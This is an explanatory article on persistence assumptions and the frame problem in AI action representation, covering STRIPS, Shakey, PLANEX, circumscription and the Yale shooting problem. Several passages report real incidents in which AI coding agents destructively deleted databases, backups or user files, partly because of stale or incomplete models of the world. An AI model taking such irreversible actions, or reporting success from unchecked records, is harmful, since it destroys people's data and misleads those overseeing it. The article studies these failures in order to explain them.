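# Persistence assumptions in how agents represent actions, and their safety consequences

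## What a persistence assumption is and how it can fail

A persistence assumption is a default rule for predicting the results of an action: whatever the action's description does not mention stays as it was. Researchers in artificial intelligence also call it inertia. The abstract *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states the rule as "Generally, things remain as they were". It came out of work in the 1960s on the frame problem, the problem of stating and inferring what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged thing. The rule matters for any agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a robot, a planning program or a language model with access to a computer.

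Many agents combine a persistence assumption with the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact absent from the agent's records as false. Together, these assumptions let an agent act on a short description of a very large world, but they also affect which changes it will miss.

### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose a company tells a software agent to free 50 gigabytes on the main disk of a computer that several people share. The agent can only list the contents of one folder, move a file to a folder on a second disk, or delete a file.

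A fluent is a fact or quantity that can change over time, such as "`survey.csv` exists", "the main disk has 12 gigabytes free" or "the payroll program runs". A state is the value of every fluent at one moment. The agent has only records of the values it has observed or worked out, not the state itself.

The agent also has an action model for each action, which specifies when the action is possible (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). *EECS 3401*, a set of university lecture slides (Batusov, 2020), gives typical examples. A robot can pick up an object only if the robot is holding nothing and is next to the object, and the object is not heavy. Dropping a fragile object breaks it. The disk agent's action models might look like this:

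| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| list(folder) | The folder exists | None on the disk; the agent's records gain the names, sizes and dates of the files in the folder |
| move(file, folder) | The file exists; the target folder holds no file of the same name | The target folder exists, because the tool creates it if it is missing; the file is there and no longer in its old folder; free space on the main disk rises by the file's size |
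| delete(file) | The file exists | The file no longer exists; free space rises by the file's size |

Say the main disk has 12 gigabytes free and `survey.csv` takes up 5. To predict the result of deleting it, the agent first applies the listed effects: the file is gone and 17 gigabytes are free. Everything else comes from persistence. `notes.txt` still exists, it is still in its folder, and the payroll program still runs. As a rule for any fluent F and any action:

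> value of F after the action = the value that the action's effects give to F, if they cover F; otherwise, the value of F before the action

Without the "otherwise" clause, an agent can deduce very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* demonstrates this with two formulas, one giving an object a new colour when someone paints it and the other giving it a new position when someone moves it. If someone paints an object blue and then carries it into the garden, logic alone yields its new position but not its colour, because the formulas don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. Similarly, without the clause, the disk agent could not infer that `survey.csv` was still gone after deleting it and then moving `notes.txt`.

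The closed-world assumption applies within a single moment. The agent's records contain the files that exist and leave out the endless files that do not. To check whether a folder already holds a `notes.txt`, the agent looks for an entry, finds none and concludes that the answer is no. (Logicians later gave this inference an exact form.)

### Why an agent needs some default

In principle, a designer could replace the persistence assumption with frame axioms, each stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, there are 100,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes five fluents, 500 pairs involve a change and the other 99,500 would need frame axioms. Batusov puts the number of statements at twice the number of pairs, because a true fluent that stays true and a false one that stays false need separate statements.

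A modern computer can easily store 200,000 trivial statements, but somebody has to produce them, and each new fluent adds another hundred pairs to consider. A harder problem is that an agent can observe only a small part of the world at once. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, Pollock described perception as a form of sampling and gave the example of a robot that must read two meters and press one of two buttons, depending on which reading is higher. The robot can look at only one meter at a time. When it turns to the second, it can no longer see the first, so it can compare them only by assuming that the first reading has not changed.

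The disk agent has the same difficulty with `move`, because the action's preconditions concern two folders and `list` shows only one. If a cautious designer replaced persistence with the opposite default, every fluent an action does not cover would become unknown. Listing either folder would then erase what the agent had learned about the other, so the agent could never establish that any move was possible.

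Pollock argued that an agent cannot learn from experience which things stay the same unless it starts by presuming that things persist. To learn that a property is stable, an agent has to examine the same object at two different times, and it recognises the object largely by its perceptible properties. If all of those fluctuated wildly, it could not tell which object was which. On the shared computer, an agent that wants to know whether file sizes are stable has to presume that file names are. The argument concerns only where learning starts. Once the agent has a general presumption, it can discover that log files change every hour and old photographs almost never do, so the argument does not support treating all fluents alike forever.

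Persistence assumptions are reliable only for a well-chosen set of fluents, because whether most things stay the same depends on how the world is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Similarly, if every file has the fluent "is on a disk with more than 15 gigabytes free", deleting `survey.csv` changes that fluent for every remaining file. Some actions, such as reformatting the disk, change a great deal under any sensible choice of fluents.

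### Four ways to be wrong

An omitted effect is a change that the agent's own action causes but its action model leaves out. The payroll program on the shared computer links to a file called `rates.dat`, which nobody has opened by hand for years. The agent deletes it. The model of `delete` covers only the file and the free space, so the agent's records still show the payroll program as working, but the program fails to run at the end of the month. If the model included the law that a program runs only while the files it links to exist, the agent could derive the broken program as an indirect effect, or ramification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the location of the cup but not of the spoon resting in it.

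In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reported that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted both. This fits the pattern of an omitted effect, although nobody has established what the agent predicted, and Crane of PocketOS also blamed access tokens with overly broad permissions. PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway's web dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay.

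An outside change is one caused by something other than the agent. Suppose that at 10:00 the agent lists a folder and finds that nobody has edited `survey.csv` since 2023. At 10:02 a colleague opens the file and adds a morning's corrections. At 10:05 the agent deletes it as abandoned. Classical planning, the study of how to find action sequences in simplified worlds, assumes that such changes don't happen. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists a "static world, just one actor" among its simplifying assumptions. Security researchers call the gap between checking a resource and using it "time-of-check to time-of-use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents, which read a resource in one step and act on it in a later one as though it could not have changed in between.

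An agent can also make a mistake because of an unrecorded fact, something true that the agent takes to be false because its records lack it. The second disk has a folder named `backup`, which the agent has never listed. The agent decides to move `survey.csv` there. Its model requires that the target folder hold no file of the same name. The agent has no record of such a file, so under the closed-world assumption it treats the precondition as satisfied. But the folder holds last year's `survey.csv`, and the move overwrites it. The persistence assumption did not cause this error, because nothing had changed before the agent acted.

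In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer writing as alexeyondata, described a real case on a larger scale. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure and keeps a file recording what it has built. That file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform proceeded as if no infrastructure existed and began to duplicate a system that was already running.

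Grigorev's system then suffered a worse loss. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traced it to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but Grigorev's own timeline shows a second error in between. During the cleanup, the agent unpacked an archive from the old computer, which replaced the current record file with an older one describing the live system. The agent then ran the command that destroys everything listed in the record file, apparently still expecting it to remove only the duplicates. The command deleted a course platform with two and a half years of student work. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, which Grigorev had not expected. The cloud provider restored the database about 24 hours later.

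The last kind of error is a failed effect, a change that the action model includes but that does not happen. For example, the agent tries to move twenty old files into a new folder, `archive`. In its model, `move` creates the destination folder if it doesn't exist. This time the agent lacks permission to create the folder, so the move fails, but its records now list `archive` as containing twenty files.

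When an action doesn't have its described effect, the error comes from assuming that the action's description is correct, not from assuming persistence. Persistence applies only to fluents that the description leaves out, and the description of `move` includes the new folder. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists the assumption of correct descriptions among the simplifications in its planning chapter, stating that actions are deterministic and that the agent can predict their consequences.

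Persistence can still prolong such an error. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts how Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent to move a folder's contents into a new folder. By Gupta's analysis, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files one at a time. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. The sequence began with a failed effect, and persistence kept the nonexistent folder in the agent's representation from one step to the next. The renaming, which caused the files to be overwritten, was an omitted effect.

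Some cases are harder to classify. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why the model GPT-5.6, running in the coding agent Codex, had deleted some users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder. This was a failed effect if the redefinition did not take effect, but it belongs to none of the four kinds if the model wrote the wrong command. Sottiaux called it "an honest mistake", which is consistent with either explanation.

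### Not noticing and not considering

An agent fails to notice a change when the world already differs from its records and checking again would show the difference. The colleague's edit and the missing `archive` folder are examples. The old file in `backup` is effectively another, because one `list` action would have revealed it, although nothing had changed.

Failing to consider a change is different, because the change hasn't happened yet and the action itself will cause it. Before the agent deletes `rates.dat`, the payroll program still runs, and the agent could list every folder on both disks without learning that the deletion will stop the program. To foresee the damage, the agent needs to know the law that connects programs to their files and apply it before deleting the file.

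An agent that has the law can still fail to predict a change. Many symbolic programs use what the researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the program updates the parts of its records that it assumes have changed and does not examine the rest. A tea-making robot that works this way never checks its record of a spoon, because its goal doesn't involve one. Similarly, a novice chess player can know every rule needed to foresee the opponent's reply and still be surprised by it.

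Looking again can reveal changes that have already happened, but it takes an extra action each time and still leaves a short gap before the next action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this gap in web-browsing agents. The page can keep changing while the language model interprets it and chooses an action, and an outside program has no standard way to freeze it. Checking the page immediately before acting reduces the risk. Such a check would not have saved the payroll program. The agent could discover the omitted effect afterwards by testing the program, but that would be too late if nobody had kept a copy of `rates.dat`.

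### Why the errors stay hidden

When either default fails, the agent's records can still be consistent with one another. After the deletion of `rates.dat`, the records contain "`rates.dat` does not exist" and "the payroll program runs". These entries conflict only for someone who knows that the program needs the file, and the agent's model lacks that law. Similarly, rereading the 10:00 listing will not reveal that it is out of date. An agent that checks its records against one another will therefore find nothing wrong, and if it writes its final report from them, it will report success.

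The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying difficulty as how a robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs its action affected, since only then could it safely assume that the rest of the world was untouched. The evidence has to come from outside the records. Gupta found out by looking for the new folder. Grigorev knew the system already existed, and so stopped the first Terraform run when it listed many new resources, but learned of the later deletion only when the course platform stopped responding.

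That leaves the questions of what these defaults cause agents to miss in practice, what harm results, and whether learned agents acquire the defaults at all. Nobody writes a persistence rule into a language model, and only some of its mistakes are the kind such a rule would produce. *ProRAC* (2025) used language models to work out the results of actions step by step. The models sometimes left out indirect effects, as an agent relying on persistence would, but they also changed the states of objects unrelated to the action, which a persistence rule would have prevented.

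## Situation calculus, STRIPS and the robot Shakey, 1963–1972

In 1963 John McCarthy published a first version of the situation calculus, a logical notation in which a program could prove what its actions would achieve. McCarthy and Hayes replaced it with a fuller version in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). When they applied it to an ordinary telephone call, they encountered the frame problem.

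### Situations and a telephone call

In the situation calculus, a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could write one down in full, so a program holds only some facts about it. Situations can also be hypothetical. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Mr. Smith who has been offered $250 for his car. He cannot work out everything about the situation that would follow a sale, but he can work out enough to refuse.

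A fluent here is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, such as true or false for "p has a telephone". The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p carries out action a in situation s. Because the result is itself a situation, a second action can start from it, so a plan can be written as nested result expressions.

In the telephone example, p wants to talk to q. The plan is to look up q's number in the telephone book and then dial it. At the start, p has the book and a telephone, and q is at home and in the book. An effect axiom, which states what an action changes, describes dialing. Slightly simplified, it reads:

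> at-home(q, s) and has-telephone(p, s) → in-conversation(p, q, result(p, dial q's number, s))

Another effect axiom states that p knows the number after looking it up. These seem to be enough, but the proof fails at the second step. The dialing takes place in the situation that follows the lookup, and no axiom implies that p still has a telephone in that situation or that q is still at home. The proof needs frame axioms, such as:

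> has-telephone(p, s) → has-telephone(p, result(p, look up q's number, s))

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting the lookup axiom so that p still has the telephone and q is still at home after the lookup. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". Whether p still has the telephone depends on what p's own action does, but q could leave home for reasons unrelated to p. The repaired axiom therefore ruled out an outside change as well as an unwanted effect of the lookup.

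With n actions and m fluents, they estimated, a designer might have to write mn such conditions, or 2mn by Batusov's way of counting.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested treating an action like an assignment in a programming language. The statement "location(p) := y" changes one variable and leaves the others alone. In the same way, a designer would list the fluents an action changes, "all others being presumed unchanged".

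McCarthy and Hayes also sketched a logic with the operator "normally", because no list of exceptions to the effect axioms would be complete. In their telephone example, somebody might have torn the page out of the book, the entry might be wrong, or the telephone system might be out of order. With "normally", a program that held no statement to the contrary could conclude that the call would probably succeed. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

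### From Green's planner to the STRIPS rule

Cordell Green, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), used the situation calculus and a general theorem prover to plan for a robot. To have box B moved to place b, the user asked the program to prove that there is a situation in which B is at b. A suitable proof constructs that situation as a series of nested actions applied to the starting situation. Reading the actions from the innermost outward gives the plan.

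In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) made two objections to Green's method. The first was that Green's program mixed the search through possible sequences of actions with the search through the logical consequences of the facts in a single state, which was grossly inefficient. The second, which they considered "even more serious", was that the program needed frame axioms, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Each time the program considered a move, it might then have to prove again that box B was still in the same place.

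Their own planner, STRIPS (for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), had no frame axioms. Its action models, which they called operators, name only the relations that an action affects, and the program would "assume that the unnamed relations remain valid in the new world model". Each operator has a precondition, a delete list of facts that the action may make untrue, and an add list of facts that it makes true. The rule for predicting the next state is:

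> new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

An ordinary procedure applies this rule outside the logic. The theorem prover works only within one state at a time, checking whether an action is possible in that state and whether the state satisfies the goal. This separation also dealt with the objection about mixed searches.

When STRIPS deleted a fact from its model, it treated the fact as unknown, not false. Nilsson and Fikes had the program delete any fact it could no longer guarantee, and accepted that this would sometimes remove facts that were still true. In their worked example, the goal is to have box B at place k and box C anywhere except place c. After the robot pushes C away, the model no longer contains "C is at c", but STRIPS does not take the absence as proof that C is elsewhere. To prove that, it must apply a further rule, that an object in one place is not in any other,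 to C's new position. The original STRIPS thus had a persistence assumption without a general closed-world assumption.

The same assumption saved memory. A search for a plan generates many hypothetical states, and copying hundreds of facts into each was impractical. Nilsson and Fikes expected most facts to describe things the robot never alters, such as walls and doors, so the program stored each state as a short list of differences from the initial state.

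### A two-step plan by hand

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gave a small example in which a robot fetches a box from the next room. The robot is in room R1 and the box is in R2. Door D1 connects R1 and R2, and door D2 connects R2 and R3. The goal is to have a box in R1. Two operators are available:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
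|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door | The robot is in the first room; the door connects it to the second | The robot's old room | The robot is in the second room |
| Push a box through a door | The robot and the box are in the first room; the door connects it to the second | The robot's old room; the box's old room | The robot and the box are in the second room |

STRIPS works backward from the goal. It tries to prove from the starting facts that a box is in R1, and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds the push. The push requires the robot to be in R2, which the other operator can achieve by moving it through D1. The robot can do this immediately, so the plan is to go through D1 and then push the box back through it.

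| Fact | Start | After going | After pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's room | R1 | R2 | R1 |
| Box's room | R2 | R2 | R1 |
| D1 connects R1 and R2 | True | True | True |
| D2 connects R2 and R3 | True | True | True |

The important entry is the box's room in the middle column. The robot can push the box only if the box is still in R2 when the robot arrives. The operator for going through a door does not mention boxes, so STRIPS keeps the box in R2 by default. If someone carries the box to R3 while the robot is on its way, the plan fails, even though both operators are correct.

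### Derived facts and missing deletions

A delete list is harder to write when some facts follow from others. Suppose the model contains the positions of boxes B1 and B2, and STRIPS has inferred from them that the boxes are next to each other. If the robot then pushes B1 across the room, the push deletes B1's old position, but the inferred fact would remain because nobody listed it.

Nilsson and Fikes handled this by choosing a set of primitive relations, such as an object's position, and requiring delete lists to cover only these. STRIPS stored each derived fact with the primitive facts it depended on, and before using it checked that all of them were still in the model. "B1 is next to B2" therefore lapses once B1's old position is deleted. This early method of dealing with indirect effects did not require the designer of `push` to foresee every consequence of moving a box.

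Writing a STRIPS operator required somebody to know what each fact depended on, and the operators for Shakey's later experiments suggest how hard that could be. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints them from the project's reports. An action called BLOCK pushes a box in front of a door and removes the fact that the door is unblocked. Another action, PUSH, can move a box to any coordinates in the room, but its delete list covers only where the robot and the box are and what they are next to. Going by the lists alone, a robot could use PUSH to leave a box in a doorway and still predict that the doorway was clear. Storing dependencies would be awkward here. A doorway is clear only if no box is in it, so the program would have to store that fact with the position of every box and drop it whenever any box moved.

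A missing deletion can also leave an object in two places in the model. If the push operator in the two-step plan failed to delete the box's old room, the final state would have the box in both R1 and R2. STRIPS could still prove that a box was in R1, so the plan would look successful, but in a later task the robot might go to R2 for a box that was no longer there. The error could be worse if the model also contained the rule that an object is in only one place. The state would then contradict itself, and in logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that the robot has reached its goal.

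Fikes and colleagues met this problem when they extended STRIPS to reuse plans. After solving a task, the program replaced the names of particular boxes and places with variables. One plan pushed a first box to one location and a second box to another. The boxes were different in the original task, so the second push did not delete the first box's position. But if a later task used the same box for both variables, the plan would imply that the box ended up at two locations. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by adding the condition that the first position persists only if the two boxes are different.

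In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) described their solution to the frame problem as "vague and flawed". They noted that many years passed before Vladimir Lifschitz and others gave the rule a precise meaning.

### What happened on the robot

SRI developed the robot Shakey, a wheeled cart about the size of a small refrigerator, between 1966 and 1972. It had a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a computer controlled it by radio. In the 1972 experiments, its world consisted of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high. The team made this world easy to see, with plain painted boxes, even lighting and almost no shadows.

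STRIPS assumed that only one action happened at a time, that nothing else changed the world and that every action was effectively instantaneous. But Fikes and Nilsson wrote that the state after an action "often differed" from the one the planner expected, because of inadequacies in the robot's model, its moving parts or both. The project reports describe boxes slipping off the push bar and wheels stopping short when the robot hit something. Most of these errors were intended effects that did not occur or facts that were wrong from the start.

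Shakey supplemented the persistence assumption for its own position with an estimate of the error in its coordinates, which a maintenance program increased after every movement. When the estimated error became too large for the task, the robot photographed a landmark, such as a door jamb, and corrected its coordinates. Because the estimate grew only when the robot moved, it would not reveal that someone had moved a box while the robot was standing still.

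For objects, the team used a limited closed-world assumption. The model marked each room as known or unknown, and the robot was assumed never to meet a new object in a known room. After a collision, the robot looked for the object it had hit if the room was unknown, but in a known room it took the collision as a sign that its recorded position was wrong and looked for a landmark. If someone left an extra box in a known room, Shakey could hit it and then check its own coordinates instead of looking for the box.

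Each routine that moved the robot recorded any new information in the shared model instead of sending error messages to other routines. The routine that had called it then read the model to decide what to do next. If an action failed and nothing in the model changed, the calling routine would find the same conditions and choose the same action again, possibly forever. To prevent this, the programmers limited repetitions, normally to three.

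### How PLANEX chose the next step

Execution monitoring means comparing the observed world with the predicted one while carrying out a plan. Fikes and Nilsson described it as "relatively unexplored", because most earlier programs solved puzzles, played chess or proved theorems, where actions always have their described effects. Shakey's monitor was a program called PLANEX.

An exact comparison would have been useless, since the real state almost never matched the predicted one in every detail and most differences did not matter. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, therefore had PLANEX work out, for each point in the plan, which facts the rest of the plan needed. He called this set a kernel. The last kernel contains the facts that prove the goal. The others follow by working backward:

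> kernel before step i = facts that step i needs + (kernel after step i − facts that step i adds)

For the two-step plan, the last kernel is "BOX1 is a box" and "BOX1 is in R1". The push makes the second condition true, so the kernel before the push keeps only "BOX1 is a box" and adds the conditions the push requires, which are that the robot and the box are in R2 and that D1 connects the rooms. The kernel before the first step is the same, except that the robot must be in R1. None of the kernels includes door D2.

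PLANEX stored all the kernels of a plan in one triangle table, so called because the filled cells form a triangle. Each row contains the facts that one step needs, and each column shows where those facts come from. Fikes and colleagues also listed effects that no later step used, which this simplified version leaves out:

| Needed for | Already true at the start | Added by going | Added by pushing |
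|---|---|---|---|
| Going | Robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
| Pushing | Box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Robot in R2 | |
| Goal | BOX1 is a box | | Box in R1 |

The kernel before the push is the rectangle formed by the "pushing" row and everything below it, without the last column, because the push has not happened yet. It contains exactly the facts that must be true for the push to work and finish the task. Since neighboring kernels share many cells, PLANEX could scan the table from the bottom left and test each fact only once.

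After every action, PLANEX went through the following steps:

1. Test the goal kernel, and stop if all its facts are true.
2. Otherwise, test the earlier kernels, starting with the one nearest the goal.
3. At the first true kernel, carry out the step that follows it, then begin again from the goal.
4. If no kernel is true, ask STRIPS for a new plan.

If the robot tries to go through D1 but stalls in R1, the kernel before the push is false and the one before the first step is true, so PLANEX tries the door again. If the robot finds the box already in R1, the goal kernel is true and PLANEX stops. If it finds the box in R3, no kernel is true and the robot needs a new plan.

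Fikes worked through a longer example to show what he expected the system to do. The robot has to bring three boxes together, but its model contains three mistakes: the first box is not at its recorded position, another box is not recorded, and a door recorded as open is closed. The robot bumps into the unrecorded box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. When it finds no box at the first box's recorded position, it takes another picture and discovers that the first box is already beside the second. PLANEX then skips the step of pushing them together. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a route through another room.

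The team later ran and filmed a similar experiment on the real robot. Shakey entered one room on its way to another and found a box blocking the next door. Because the plan had variables for the rooms and doors, PLANEX could substitute different ones, and it rerouted the robot through a fourth room without a new plan from STRIPS. According to the description of the planned experiment in Nilsson's collection, the team intended to put the box in the only room that the model marked as unknown. The result therefore shows that Shakey could recover from an unexpected obstacle in a room where its designers had already marked its knowledge as incomplete.

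PLANEX kept an old plan when it could because planning was slow. When STRIPS could not reuse earlier plans in the 1972 tests, it took about 3 to 14 minutes to solve each of the first four problems and could not solve the fifth.

### What PLANEX could not detect

PLANEX ignored every change outside the kernels. Fikes and colleagues distinguished an action's "important effects", which later steps or the goal need, from its "side effects", and PLANEX checked only the important effects. If the robot knocked over a lamp while fetching the box, the kernels would be unaffected and PLANEX would report success. The same would happen with the disk agent that deleted `rates.dat`. Its goal was 50 gigabytes of free space, so no kernel would contain the fact that the payroll program runs. An ignored change can also disrupt later plans, because the model keeps the old fact and the next plan may depend on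 it.

PLANEX could also miss a change to a fact in a kernel, because it tested the facts against the robot's model, not against the world. If a colleague removed the box from R2 while the robot was still in R1, the kernel would include "the box is in R2", but the model would too, so the test would pass. The robot would detect the change only when one of its routines touched or photographed the place where the box should have been. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged that the monitor took the sensor reports as given. It made no allowance for sensor errors, and it did not trigger another observation when it could not determine whether a fact was true.

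Fikes and colleagues also considered what the system should do when an action repeatedly fails to produce an effect on its operator's add list. The system might remove the effect from the list, restrict the preconditions to cases where the action works, or change the routine that moves the robot. They had no algorithm for any of these remedies, and all three depend on a listed effect failing to appear. If an action had an effect that nobody had listed, the system would have no prediction to compare with what happened.

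## Making persistence a rule of logic, 1978–1997

STRIPS applied its persistence assumption through a procedure outside logic, so nobody could prove when its predictions would be correct. From the late 1970s, researchers tried to write this assumption as a rule of logic. The main obstacle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Default assumptions have exceptions, so a program that assumes a file still exists must be able to withdraw that conclusion when it is told that somebody deleted the file. Logics that allow this are called nonmonotonic.

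### "Nothing else is true"

In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave the closed-world assumption an exact form for databases. It applies to every simple statement P, meaning one without "not", "and" or "or":

> if the database does not imply P, conclude "not P"

The test is what the database implies, not what it lists, so a designer can leave out any fact that follows from the others.

The rule fails when an agent knows that one of two things is true but not which. Suppose a colleague tells the disk agent that a contract is in the folder `legal` or the folder `sales`. The records imply neither location, so the rule yields "not in `legal`" and "not in `sales`", which together contradict what the colleague said.

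McCarthy's circumscription, published in 1980, avoids this contradiction. To circumscribe a property P is to assume that the only things with the property are those that must have it. If A(P) stands for everything the program knows about P, circumscription adds the following:

> for every property P′: if A(P′) is true and everything with P′ also has P, then P′ and P apply to exactly the same things

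Logicians usually work with models, which are complete ways the world could be that make all the program's axioms true. A model is minimal if no other model gives P to only some of the same things. The program may conclude whatever is true in all the minimal models. The contract example has two minimal models, one with the contract in `legal` and one with it in `sales`. The agent can therefore conclude that the contract is not in `payroll`, but it can't tell which of the other two folders holds it.

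Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), quoted the puzzle McCarthy used to motivate the idea. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, because nobody said there was no bridge. After hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that could dismiss both the bridge and the leak without a list of everything that is absent.

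### "Nothing else changes"

To apply circumscription to the frame problem, McCarthy introduced a predicate, AB, for "abnormal". One axiom then covers every fact and every event:

> if fact f is true in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to event e in s, then f is true after e

The designer states the exceptions: for example, being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. Circumscribing AB makes everything else normal, so facts persist unless an axiom forces them to change. With Reiter's default logic, another nonmonotonic system from 1980, the designer can also avoid listing everything an action leaves unchanged. In *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, Gryz (2013) writes the default as a single rule: if a fact is true before an action, and assuming it stays true contradicts nothing else, conclude that it stays true.

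These rules seemed to express exactly what STRIPS did. Hanks and McDermott's *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986) tested them on a story short enough that the right answer was obvious.

### The Yale shooting problem

A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The story needs four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the first situation, S0.
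2. After a load event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterward, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Facts that are not abnormal persist.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded when the shot comes. But minimising abnormality allows two different histories:

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
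|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | "Alive", with respect to the shot | "Loaded", with respect to the wait |

The unintended model satisfies every axiom. Axiom 3 applies only when the gun is loaded, so it does not apply at S2. Axiom 4 allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait as long as this change is abnormal in the model.

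The unintended model is also minimal. Every model has at least one abnormality, because otherwise the gun would stay loaded and axiom 3 would create an abnormality at the shot. Each of the two models has exactly one, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other.

Circumscription does exclude some strange histories. Suppose the person dies during the wait while the gun stays loaded. That death is one abnormality, and axiom 3 adds a second at the shot. The intended model has only the second, so its set of abnormalities is smaller and circumscription excludes this history.

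Because two minimal models remain, the program can conclude only what is true in both. It can prove that the person is alive at S2, but about S3 it can prove only that the person is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in Reiter's default logic and in a third system, developed by McDermott and Jon Doyle. They also reproduced it with a different representation of time.

The two histories come from assuming normality in different orders. A reasoner working forward from S0 assumes that waiting is normal, so it concludes that the gun stays loaded and the shot kills. A reasoner working backward from S3 first assumes that the shot is normal for "alive", deduces that the gun was not loaded, and must then treat the wait as abnormal. Circumscription treats both orders equally.

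Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which selects the intended model. Vladimir Lifschitz developed a version of circumscription that could express such a preference. Hanks and McDermott accepted that these methods gave the right answer, but objected that circumscription was no longer determining it, because the designer had to know which history was correct and then find an axiom that selected it. They also thought "as late as possible" would fail for long delays, because if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

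### The stolen car

Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence*, also from 1986, defines the forward-in-time preference exactly and gives a counterexample to his own method. A "clipping" is a moment when a fact stops being true. One history is at least as good as another if, for each clipping in the first, the second contains either the same clipping or an earlier one that the first avoids. In the shooting story, the gun's unexplained unloading comes before the death, so the history in which the gun stays loaded is better.

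Suppose, though, that Kautz leaves his car in a parking lot in the morning and later learns that it is gone. The method keeps the car in the lot as long as possible, which implies that it vanished just before he found out. But a thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked. Kautz called the inference "clearly unreasonable" and thought that "we can't handle persistence properly until we have a richer theory of causation". He argued that time order usually works because causes come before their effects. Nothing in the car example explains the theft, whereas the death in the shooting example has a known cause that depends on the gun.

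The error would matter to an agent trying to find out what it had broken. Suppose the disk agent deletes `rates.dat` on the 3rd and discovers on the 30th that the payroll program does not run. If its model has no law connecting the deletion to the failure, Kautz's rule will place the failure just before the discovery. The agent would infer that the program still worked after the deletion and would suspect whatever it did last.

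### When STRIPS is correct

Lifschitz worked out what had to be true for the older procedure to give correct predictions. In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), he compared each operator with what the action really does to the world. In the simplest useful case, an operator is sound if the following hold in every state where its preconditions are true:

1. The action is possible.
2. Everything on the add list is true afterward.
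3. Every simple fact that was true before, and is not on the delete list, is still true afterward.

If the initial model is correct and every operator is sound, every later state that STRIPS predicts is also correct, however long the plan. Condition 3 restates the persistence assumption as a claim about the world that can be true or false of each operator.

The condition covers only simple facts because almost no operator could satisfy it for compound ones. If the lamp is off, the statement "the robot is in R1 or the lamp is on" is true while the robot is in R1 and becomes false when it leaves, yet no sensible delete list would include that statement. Lifschitz therefore required any compound statement in the model to be true in every possible state, as "an object is in only one place" is. His more general version lets the designer choose which statements to treat like simple facts.

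Shakey's PUSH operator fails condition 3 if Shakey's model records that a doorway is clear, because a pushed box can block the doorway. The disk agent's `delete` also fails it, because deleting `rates.dat` stops the payroll program. STRIPS cannot detect either failure from its operators alone, because soundness depends on facts outside them.

### Reiter's successor state axiom

In *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1991), Reiter returned to classical logic. His approach requires, for each fluent, a complete list of what can make it true or false. He combined ideas from several earlier researchers and used these lists to replace the frame axioms.

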